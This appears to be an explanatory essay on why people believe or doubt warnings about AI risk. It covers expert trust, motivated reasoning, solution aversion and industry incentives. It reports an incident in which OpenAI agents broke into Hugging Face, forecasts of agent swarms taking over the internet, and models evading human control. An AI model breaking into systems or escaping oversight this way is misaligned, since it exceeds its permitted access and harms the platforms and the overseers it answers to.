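# Motivated Reasoning and Distrust in Public Attitudes Toward AI Risk

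## How people judge warnings about AI that they cannot check

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. The term covers job losses, criminal misuse, and AI systems escaping the control of the people who run them. Existential risk, the most extreme kind, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. Few people can examine the evidence for any of these risks themselves. They hear about the danger from company heads, scientists and politicians, so their opinion of it depends partly on what they think of the speaker. Most of the evidence on how this works for AI, and most of the debate about it, comes from the United States.

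In September 2026, American television viewers heard warnings about AI that most of them could not check. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a post on X, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the dangers were real and that the industry had lied about them for too long. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though he put the chance of disaster very low if the industry takes the right path.

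In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Members of the public can confirm the break-in from the news, since OpenAI disclosed it, but they cannot test his other claims. Judging what the next swarm could do takes specialists, some of whom work for Amodei. People who take his word for it are trusting someone who sells AI for a living and has just said that his industry lied.

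Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad approaches, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the people testifying about it. Laypeople are unlikely to do the first well because they lack the experts' training. For the second, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments that experts make against each other, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track record.

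All five are available for AI, and they point in different directions. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, has a Nobel Prize. Anthropic's head also warns about AI, and the company has a clear financial interest, having raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. Agreement among experts is hard to weigh. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds little evidence. A layperson has trouble telling how many AI researchers reached their fears independently.

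### Four claims inside one warning

A warning like Amodei's contains at least four claims: that AI is, or soon will be, highly capable, that it is dangerous, that a given remedy is the right one, and that the people giving the warning deserve credit for it. A person can accept some of these and reject others, and public figures hold a surprising range of combinations.

Some people reject claims about AI's capability but still see harm in it. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans quotes the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, who describes AI as "just a word guessing program" but complains that bosses are firing productive workers to make room for it. These positions are consistent, because people can lose their jobs to a bad machine if managers believe in it. But Doctorow's view does rule out any danger that requires a capable system, above all existential risk.

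Others accept that AI is capable but play down its danger. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, equated calls for more safety measures with abandoning the race for AI dominance. Someone who thought AI was only autocomplete would not worry about losing that race.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, spoke one after the other at a Washington conference on AI. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that they agreed on little beyond the danger. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more capable than any human and beyond human control) and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut off China's AI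 sector altogether. Amodei told CBS News that a complete ban was the wrong approach.

Believing that AI is dangerous is separate from trusting the people who warn about it. Bannon, for example, believes in the threat but thinks the people now warning of it are frauds. In Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, he accuses the AI companies of covering up the danger of their own products and using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel." Conversely, someone could think Amodei is honest but wrong about the danger.

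People go wrong when they let their judgment of one claim affect their judgment of another. Believing that the people giving a warning deserve no credit, or that one could never support a ban, does not imply that there is no danger. The same error also unites people who disagree. Someone who thinks AI is a con and someone who thinks Anthropic is scaring Congress to shut out smaller rivals will both scoff at the same interview, but the second complaint makes sense only if AI is worth monopolizing.

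### Who warns, and who distrusts whom

The heads of the largest AI companies, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, now warn publicly about AI. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* quotes a post in which Altman warned that humans could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could gain too much power through it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay. Employees go further than their bosses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account of what researchers believe.

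Scientists outside the companies are a second group. Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were on the horizon. International Business Times reported both statements.

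The effective altruism and rationalist movements worried about AI risk for years before most politicians noticed it. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort, and some of the movement's donors fund work on AI safety. The rationalist community grew up online around the aim of reasoning better and took an early interest in existential risk from AI. Its best-known writer on the subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky, dismisses percentage estimates of the risk, and the book he wrote with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

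The politicians come from both parties. Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy spoke at the same conference as Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The president, by contrast, called fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX" on September 14, Wagner and Vigdor report in *From Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, US political figures sound alarms*.

These people do not trust one another much. Sanders and Bannon distrust the executives, founders and major investors of AI companies. Coxon wrote that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly. Sacks complained that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public," and he distrusts effective altruists even more. Even Amodei distances himself from some others who warn about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticized "doomerism," meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about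 AI risk, and he blamed sensational voices for provoking a backlash. A layperson who dislikes one of the people warning about AI has therefore learned little about the others.

### Motivated reasoning and its neighbors

Critics on every side explain their opponents' views by motive, so the terms need careful definition. The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both kinds affect which memories, rules and methods people use in their reasoning. Accuracy goals favor the methods that seem most appropriate, and directional goals favor those most likely to produce the desired conclusion.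 "Motivated reasoning" now commonly refers only to the directional kind, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favors the conclusion they want.

Two people might read Amodei's essay with different motives. One is a senator's aide who has to brief the senator on it and expects hard questions, so the aide has every reason to get it right. The other is a software engineer with savings in AI shares who would like the essay to be wrong. The engineer recalls the technology scares that came to nothing, forgets the ones that proved justified, and still feels fair. Kunda, using a phrase from earlier researchers, calls this an "illusion of objectivity" because people do not notice that they would have looked for different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

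According to Kunda, however, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The engineer will struggle to deny that the Hugging Face break-in happened, but can much more easily dismiss Amodei's forecast about the internet. Nearly all of the gravest claims about AI are forecasts, which leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning, whether hopeful or fearful. The aide's good faith doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Kunda notes that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available, and the aide may not have one for judging existential risk.

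Kunda also reports an objection, raised by critics in the 1970s, that what looks like wishful thinking may be ordinary inference from prior beliefs. The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig told Kagan-Kans that the technology sector has a credibility problem because it spent the decade or so before chatbots fixated on blockchain and cryptocurrencies. Someone who remembers that may discount Amodei's warning without preferring any particular conclusion.

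Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to stay in good standing with one's group. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes people crediting and dismissing evidence in line with the beliefs that prevail in their group. An example would be a professor whose friends all regard AI as a swindle. This professor might lose friends, but no money, by conceding that Amodei had a point. The engineer guarding his savings has a financial motive instead.

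People who speak up about advanced AI do face social penalties in some circles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has spent decades discussing advanced AI with left-leaning intellectuals, told Kagan-Kans that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. His experience shows that speaking up can be unpleasant, but not that the unpleasantness changes what anyone believes. Intelligence may not protect people from motivated reasoning. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found ideologically motivated reasoning strongest among people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking.

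A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand, which voters may use to form their own view. Trump gave Republicans one when he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. A voter with no opinion on the matter might adopt his as a shortcut, without worrying about what the neighbors would think. Identity-protective cognition is involved only if the voter sees good evidence of danger and dismisses it in order to belong. Republicans had conflicting cues in September 2026. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a slowdown the day after Amodei did.

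Source credibility is how far a hearer believes a speaker, and it depends on perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. Goldman similarly distinguishes a speaker's ability to know the truth from the speaker's sincerity in telling it. Credibility differs from a party cue because it concerns the speaker's knowledge and honesty, so a voter can find Hinton credible without knowing how he votes. Hardly anyone doubts that Amodei knows how the systems work, but his role as an executive weakens trust in his sincerity. Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that newcomers hear executives say their technology might destroy the world, watch them build it anyway, and conclude that they cannot really believe it. Bannon has the opposite profile, with devoted listeners but no technical standing.

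Keeping the two parts separate also helps to sort the accusations against Anthropic. Amodei's September essay mentions hype, doomerism and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the industry they govern. The charge of doomerism implies that Amodei is sincere but mistaken, while the other two usually imply that he doesn't believe his own warnings. Critics who make all three charges at once need to explain whether they think he is sincere.

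### Distrust of a party, of a company and of elites

People distrust warnings about AI for different reasons, which pollsters and commentators often group together as "distrust." One reason is the messenger's party. A Democrat who distrusts Republicans may dismiss a warning from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, but accept the same words from Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.

Distrust of a company is narrower and easier to repair. Someone who stopped believing OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in can still believe Bengio, who does not work there, and might believe OpenAI again if outsiders could check its statements. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators employee-like access to AI companies addresses this kind of distrust.

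Distrust of elites in general is much harder to get around, because professors, laureates and regulators all belong to the distrusted group. It is also easy to confuse with a narrower distrust. Sanders and Bannon both attack "oligarchs," but Sanders wants the country's most knowledgeable scientists to write the safety rules, so his distrust of the rich does not extend to experts. Bannon says that one can never trust an oligarch's word. Taken literally, this would mean that technology leaders' warnings are not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe, and that people have to learn about the danger from someone else.

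### Three rival accounts

One explanation is that people deny the danger because of who warns of it, and are too loyal to their own group or too proud to concede that technology leaders were right. Kagan-Kans comes close to this when he likens the left's dismissal of AI to the right's older dismissal of climate change. A rival explanation is that doubting the industry's warnings is sensible, because companies profit when their products look immensely powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. A third explanation is that interested parties manufactured the fear. Its chief proponent is Sacks, who, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars.

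Kagan-Kans and Serazio try to explain why people doubt the warnings, while Sacks tries to explain why people believe them. All three could be partly right about different people.

The dispute about the doubters depends on whether executives would issue the same warnings if the danger were small, and on what would change a doubter's mind. If people doubt the warnings to protect their loyalty or pride, a trusted ally should be able to persuade them, even one who knows little about AI. If their doubt is a sensible response to a sales pitch, an expert with nothing to sell should be able to persuade them, even one they dislike. The dispute about the believers depends on whether public fear grew because of the money and messages of the groups that Sacks names, or would have grown anyway as people used AI, worried about their jobs and read about incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

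## The view that people dismiss AI risk because of who is warning them

In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans wrote in Transformer that the American left had settled on hating, mocking and ignoring AI all at once. He relied mostly on quotations. The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 had all told their readers that chatbots predict or rearrange words without understanding them. Kagan-Kans grants that this "autocomplete" view is a roughly correct description of the mechanism, though newer training methods have made it less complete. But he denies that it settles how much the systems can do. He points out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to warm a planet until one learns how the gas absorbs infrared radiation.

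In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman took the comparison further, calling the refusal to engage with AI the left's version of climate denial. He counts himself among the liberals he is criticizing. His best evidence is that skeptics have repeatedly conceded one objection and moved to another. They first called AI a word-guessing program, then granted that it could mimic but said it would never reason, then said it passed tests but had no serious business customers, and finally said it had customers but was a financial bubble.

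Someone who keeps the same conclusion after losing one argument after another probably did not reach it through those arguments. But Bregman names nobody who made all these arguments in turn. He quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky on whether machines can think, and he cites an MIT study on whether companies profit from them. If different people hold different objections, a movement can seem to change its argument even though none of its members has done so.

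The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, finds three forms of denial in respectable newspapers and magazines. Some articles call AI incompetent, others call it a "stochastic parrot" that repeats likely strings of words, and others say that it will hardly change the economy. His main example is Jia Tolentino of The New Yorker, who called AI gross and said that she had never used ChatGPT. Mounk dismisses such views as "cope" but says little about what people are coping with. He thinks AI is underhyped, yet he admits that most articles in his own magazine, Persuasion, do not touch on it, which shows that people can neglect the subject without being hostile to those who build the technology.

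Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, four members of Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab who include the philosopher Joshua May, argue that academics, writers and artists have stopped checking the quality of arguments against AI because AI threatens their income and standing. In their account, commentators supply those arguments in return for attention, and the opinions then spread to people whose jobs are safe, partly because opposing AI has become a way to show moral seriousness and solidarity. They also think that executives such as Musk and Altman have probably come to believe their own hype.

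### From disliking the messenger to disbelieving the message

Put together, these essays suggest an argument in four steps:

1. The evidence that AI is highly capable is strong.
2. Much of the left rejects that evidence.
3. The left dislikes the people whom the evidence would vindicate, above all technology leaders.
4. That dislike explains the rejection.

The argument is mainly about capability. It bears on AI risk because doubting capability, as Doctorow does, rules out the gravest dangers.

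The evidence of AI's capability is strong. Bregman cites the research group METR, which measures the coding tasks AI can complete alone by how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. AI now writes more than 90% of the code inside leading AI companies. Skeptics can point to the MIT study, which found that 95% of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. Bregman answers that the 95% includes the four-fifths of companies that never ran a pilot, and that about a quarter of the companies that did deploy AI succeeded within six months. Even on the worst reading, the MIT figures would show only that companies struggle to make money from AI, which could still be very good at mathematics or hacking.

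Bregman also offers some evidence of the danger itself. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. Bregman relies on forecasts for the larger danger of AI that builds its own successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. Bregman expects readers to object that Clark has a commercial interest, and he replies that academics with no stake in the companies have also brought their forecasts forward. A reader could accept every METR figure and still doubt Clark's 60% without being biased.

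It is harder to say who rejects the evidence. Kagan-Kans quotes magazines and academics, and he exempts The New Yorker, The New York Times and most politicians left of center. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York, told him that constituents who raise AI are worried about what it can do. That leaves a fairly small group of writers and scholars. Bregman accuses liberals, journalists and academics in general, but his evidence is no broader.

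Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, thinks the charge is false. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he cites polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, popular state laws restraining it, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. He credits left-liberal critics with much of this. Local campaigns against data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers, blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Brookings.

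The left is not responsible for all of that. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) observe in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that opposition to data centers does not follow party lines. Merchant gives some of the credit to AI executives, who keep telling the public that they mean to automate its jobs. The harms he lists are lost work, energy use and the unpaid use of artists' material. He does not say the left is winning on loss of human control. Merchant has a good case that the left takes AI seriously as a political issue, but this is compatible with Kagan-Kans's complaint that the left's intellectuals do not take AI seriously as a technology.

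In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans. Her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI policy in California, so she is describing her own colleagues. She writes that anyone on the left side of the field has to admit that many people there regard AI as hype. Her testimony is the most useful on this point because she gains nothing by embarrassing her allies, though she doesn't say how many people hold this view.

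Few people dispute that the left dislikes technology leaders. Bracy calls the way AI billionaires talk "almost comically villainous." Kumar and colleagues say that hostility to the big technology companies rose in 2024 and 2025, when many of their chief executives fell in line behind Trump. But the autocomplete view predates that rise. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Chomsky published his attack on ChatGPT in March 2023. Anger at executives who courted Trump cannot have produced those arguments, though it may well have increased their audience.

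Dislike of tech executives also only loosely matches the list of people who would be proved right. If AI turns out to be powerful and dangerous, Altman will have been right, but so will Bernie Sanders. A socialist who wanted to take the danger seriously without siding with an executive could cite Sanders.

### What it costs to concede

Even if the rest of the argument is true, people might reject the evidence for some reason other than dislike of those presenting it. The accusers need to explain how dislike leads to disbelief. The most likely explanation is that people stand to lose status, loyalty or self-image by admitting that someone they distrust was right. A left-wing professor who announces that chatbots can reason may lose the respect of friends, seem to endorse the companies, and have to own up to years of joking that chatbots were just autocomplete.

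Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor whose writing about AI is measured, announced that he would limit his posts on Bluesky because discussion of AI there had become so fraught. According to Kagan-Kans, a fairly well-known left-wing journalist wondered in reply whether they could chase him off the earth as well. Mollick did not change his mind about AI, but Bluesky's users presumably read less from him afterward. Punishing people who concede can therefore preserve a group's opinion even if it changes nobody's mind.

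How much people lose by making a concession about AI depends on what they concede. Admitting that AI is capable helps executives sell it, while admitting that it is dangerous gives the left another reason to regulate those executives. On this reasoning, left-wingers should find the danger easier to accept than the capability. Sanders accepts both, with no obvious damage to his standing among his supporters.

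Reluctance to concede a point to an opponent resembles an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation, which means rating a proposal or claim lower because an opponent made it. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Some participants read that it came from their own government and others that it came from the Palestinians. Participants rated the same plan less favorably when it was attributed to the Palestinians.

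In their next study, Maoz and colleagues gave a Palestinian plan to Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs, and each group rated it lower when it was labeled as the other side's. When a proposal seemed to come from a dovish Israeli government, Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, thought it was relatively bad for Israelis and good for their adversaries. So people can discount a proposal even from their own nation's leaders if a rival faction is in charge.

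Maoz and colleagues changed only the label, so their results show that the supposed author made the difference, but not that dislike was the reason. An Israeli who reads that Palestinians wrote a plan may reasonably suspect that its vague clauses favor Palestinians, and a third study examined how people's interpretations of the terms contribute to the effect. Kahn, Liberman and colleagues looked at emotion more directly in *Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses*, and found that Jewish-Israeli students' hatred and anger were correlated with their responses to a plan for ending the conflict. But they measured the feelings without changing them, so the students' politics could explain both the feelings and the responses.

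For AI, these results apply best to proposals. When Amodei suggests rules for his own industry, his authorship is a clue to whom the rules would favor, and people who distrust him will probably rate them lower, much as the Israelis did. The results apply less well to factual claims, such as whether a chatbot can explain how to modify a pathogen. The truth of such a claim does not depend on who would benefit from it, so the speaker's identity is useful only for judging how far to believe it.

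A recent persuasion experiment comes closer to that case, although AI was the speaker rather than the subject. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT persuaded Americans less after they heard it was biased toward the other party. The effect did not detectably vary with how much people trusted AI to give reliable information. That looks more like a reaction to an opponent than a judgment about competence, though a listener might also reasonably expect a biased source to leave things out.

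The other effect is solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) uses it to explain why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. In one experiment, members of both parties read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, along with a policy to address it. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' belief did not change with the policy.

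Campbell and Kay found the same thing among liberals. When the proposed answer to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control tended to play down how often break-ins happen. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said. Their experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so the percentages for Republicans probably come from a few dozen people in each condition and are less reliable than the direction of the finding.

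*Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a related study, tested whether appeals to conservative values could win conservatives over to environmental causes. A 2026 attempt to replicate it failed. The study changed the moral language of the appeal, while Campbell and Kay changed the remedy, so the failure is more a reason for caution about the field than a refutation of solution aversion.

The usual remedies for AI danger are regulation, treaties and bans. If solution aversion shapes attitudes toward AI, people who dislike regulation should doubt the danger and the left should readily believe in it. That prediction undercuts critics who accuse the left of dismissing AI risk through motivated reasoning. David Sacks, who treats calls for more safety measures as surrender in the race for AI, fits the pattern better than the left-wing magazine n+1 does.

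The left does have something to be averse to when the messenger proposes a remedy it dislikes, as Bregman does. He wants government safety institutes and international treaties, which progressives will like, but he also wants massive investment in data centers and fast permits for building them. A reader who has spent a year fighting a data center now has a motive to decide that AI isn't so powerful after all.

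Climate denial, the model for the comparison, may owe less to motivated reasoning than Bregman assumes. The economists Lasse Stötzer and Florian Zimmermann gave some of about 4,000 American adults a selfish reason to play down climate change by letting them take $20 at the expense of a nonprofit. They found no evidence that people played it down. The University of Bonn (2024), which took part in the study, suggests that some people may nonetheless define themselves partly by not believing in climate change. The $20 payment tested the effect of greed but not of group loyalty, which is the motive that the left's accusers have in mind.

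### Being wrong for other reasons

Kagan-Kans himself does not attribute all of the dismissal to dislike. He traces the autocomplete view to Bender's theory of language, which holds that a system that learns only from the form of words cannot, even in principle, learn their meaning. Better performance is not evidence against such a theory, and Bender has shown little sign of changing her mind as the models have improved. Even if this is a bad way to assess a technology, it is a philosophical position with its own arguments, and someone who likes Sam Altman could hold it.

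He also cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone to work in industry, partly because it offers more computing power. Those who stay at universities are on average more skeptical. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that academic publishing is so slow that papers about AI are out of date when they appear. People on the left who trust professors more than companies therefore hear mostly from skeptics, often about old models, and can end up badly misinformed even though their rule is a sensible one.

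Prior belief can distort judgment even without dislike. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated the reasoning in texts by humans and by AI. Those who thought AI incapable of logic tended to overrate the human texts. Those who thought AI could reason were also biased, overrating the AI texts and finding more fault with the human ones.

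Disappointment with technology can also help form people's political loyalties, rather than result from them. A left-wing writer at Aftermath says that being burned by their own techno-optimism was part of what turned them hard to the left.

Kumar and colleagues propose yet another motive, which is that AI threatens people's livelihoods. Their evidence comes partly from timing. Data centers existed for decades, they say, but environmental objections soared only after AI had angered people for other reasons. They also think the environmental objection is weak on its merits, since a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does. But they concede that the industry's environmental toll may double or triple within five years. Fast growth could explain the new attention as well as anger does. They add that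 exposing a motive doesn't refute an argument, and that the people under threat are often experts on the institutions that AI is changing.

Fear for one's livelihood explains hostility to AI better than it explains disbelief. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who says that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers had good reason to hate Uber, but they never doubted that the service worked. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator is in much the same position. Kumar and colleagues mostly object that bad arguments are crowding out good ones. The criticisms they consider better include mass unemployment, unchecked power for those who control AI and, at the extreme, human extinction.

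In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews describes dismissing AI risk even though he thought well of the people warning about it. In 2015, as a journalist for Vox, he went to a conference of effective altruists. He admired their work on global poverty and animal welfare but was dismayed that so many of them were preoccupied with a technology that did not exist, and he wrote an article saying so. Eleven years later, he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

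Matthews blames two habits of thought. First, he assumed that mainstream institutions would already have reacted to a danger this large. He expected computer scientists to be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers to be preparing for a shock. None of them were, and he took their silence as evidence against the danger. Second, he disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He saw himself as a grumpy empiricist, willing to discuss self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but not machines that could outwit people.

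Neither habit involves disliking anyone. The first is close to Goldman's advice that laypeople check whether other experts agree. That habit failed because most of those experts had not foreseen how well deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would work.

Matthews's concession is fairly limited. He accepts that he should have been open to the possibility that AI would transform society, and he now trusts the people who predicted it much more. He cites their record, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion in AI infrastructure investment for 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. He does not adopt the movement's estimates of the danger, on which its members disagree. He still considers yearly economic growth of 30% unlikely and thinks this kind of speculation often goes wrong. The successes he lists concern how capable AI would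 become and how much money it would attract, while nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction.

Conceding also carried little risk for Matthews by the time he did it. He had left journalism and joined the successor to Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruist movement, so he was saying that his new colleagues, among others, had been right. A columnist at The Nation who wrote the same essay would take a bigger risk.

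### Fearing a machine that works badly

Kagan-Kans is baffled that the left thinks bosses are out to replace workers with a machine that cannot do the work. Merchant offers a historical answer in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), which discusses the wide frame, a machine that spread through the English stocking trade in the early 1800s. Skilled knitters made each stocking in one piece. The wide frame produced cloth that less skilled workers stitched together crudely, and the seams soon gave way. These stockings were worse, but they were quick and cheap to make, so they undercut the knitters. The Luddites, who smashed such machines, correctly understood what the technology would do to them.

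Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers about AI and finds the same thing happening now. Companies that once paid illustrators for internal presentations accept AI pictures that are perhaps 60% or 70% as good, because no customer will see them. Translators check a machine's output for lower pay. Managers can use the prospect of automation to discourage workers from asking for a raise. Merchant grants that AI writes usable code, but he argues that the harm depends more on what employers do with the technology than on how powerful it is. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Kelly Hayes opened another interview with him by asking what happens when a technology can remake the world without working particularly well.

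Kagan-Kans is therefore wrong to find the combination mysterious. But Merchant's argument, like Doctorow's, applies only to harms that a mediocre machine can cause. Someone who reasons this way about jobs may be deeply worried about AI and still dismiss existential risk, but would tell a pollster only that they are worried.

Bracy thinks the dispute over AI's capabilities matters little politically, since AI is already reshaping society whether or not human-level AI is close. That reasoning works for her own agenda of protecting workers and curbing corporate power, but not for Sanders's ban on superintelligence, which is pointless if superintelligence is a fantasy. Bracy still gives the dispute some weight, because she doubts that progressives can offer people a vision of the future after telling them the technology is unimportant.

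Her own remedy avoids much of what makes conceding hard. At a conference in New Orleans, she met religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children AI had harmed. Nearly all of them were strangers to her, but she found that they agreed on how to govern AI. Together they wrote a declaration that combines limits on corporate power with protection of the family. A progressive can sign it and take AI seriously without thinking better of Altman or Amodei.

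## The view that the industry's interests justify doubting its warnings

People may distrust Altman and Amodei because both men sell the technology they warn about, which is a better reason than loyalty or pride. Brian Merchant made this case early, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). Altman had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was building, and Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him. He answered that when a company is selling power, fear of its product doesn't drive customers away.

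Merchant argues that fear of AI helps sell it by making ordinary users curious to try it and companies afraid of being left behind. He thought the effect on companies mattered more, because he expected OpenAI to earn most of its money from large companies. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they feared competitors would do it first, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful.

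By July 2026 Anthropic was using the theme in its advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. Companies rarely pay for advertisements they expect to hurt them, so Anthropic presumably thought the message would help it, perhaps by making it look more honest than its rivals. That fits Serazio's point that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product.

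Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, calls doomerism "another kind of AI hype" in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. She argues that doomers and boosters both hold that AI is imminent and inevitable, and differ only on whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem. Hanna adds that the two camps are often the same people. Her example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end in human extinction, whose lead author she says works at OpenAI. In fact the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before he published it.

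Both camps believe AI is powerful, but one tells people to buy it and the other tells them to stop building it, and that difference matters a great deal. The argument also has a gap, because hype means exaggeration, and nobody can tell whether a warning is exaggerated without knowing how powerful and dangerous AI is. Bender and Hanna are confident that the warnings are hype because they already believe, on other grounds, that chatbots understand nothing. A reader who doesn't share that belief learns only that the warnings are convenient for the companies, not that they are false.

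### A long record of overselling

The industry's history gives people another reason for doubt. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field's name began as marketing. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956, when they needed a label to tie together several unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. The research then produced less than its enthusiasts expected. The American government cut funding for the field after a critical report in 1966, and the British government did so after another critical report in 1973.

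The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The program failed even by its own standards. The institute thinks talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, now helps justify spending in the same way. AGI usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, but companies define it loosely and always say it is close, which keeps investors paying for bigger computers. The institute says existential risk arguments often have the same effect, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

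Many doubters are thinking of a more recent disappointment, cryptocurrencies. When Matt Bruenig complains about them, he is appealing to the technology sector's track record, which Goldman counts as proper evidence for a layperson.

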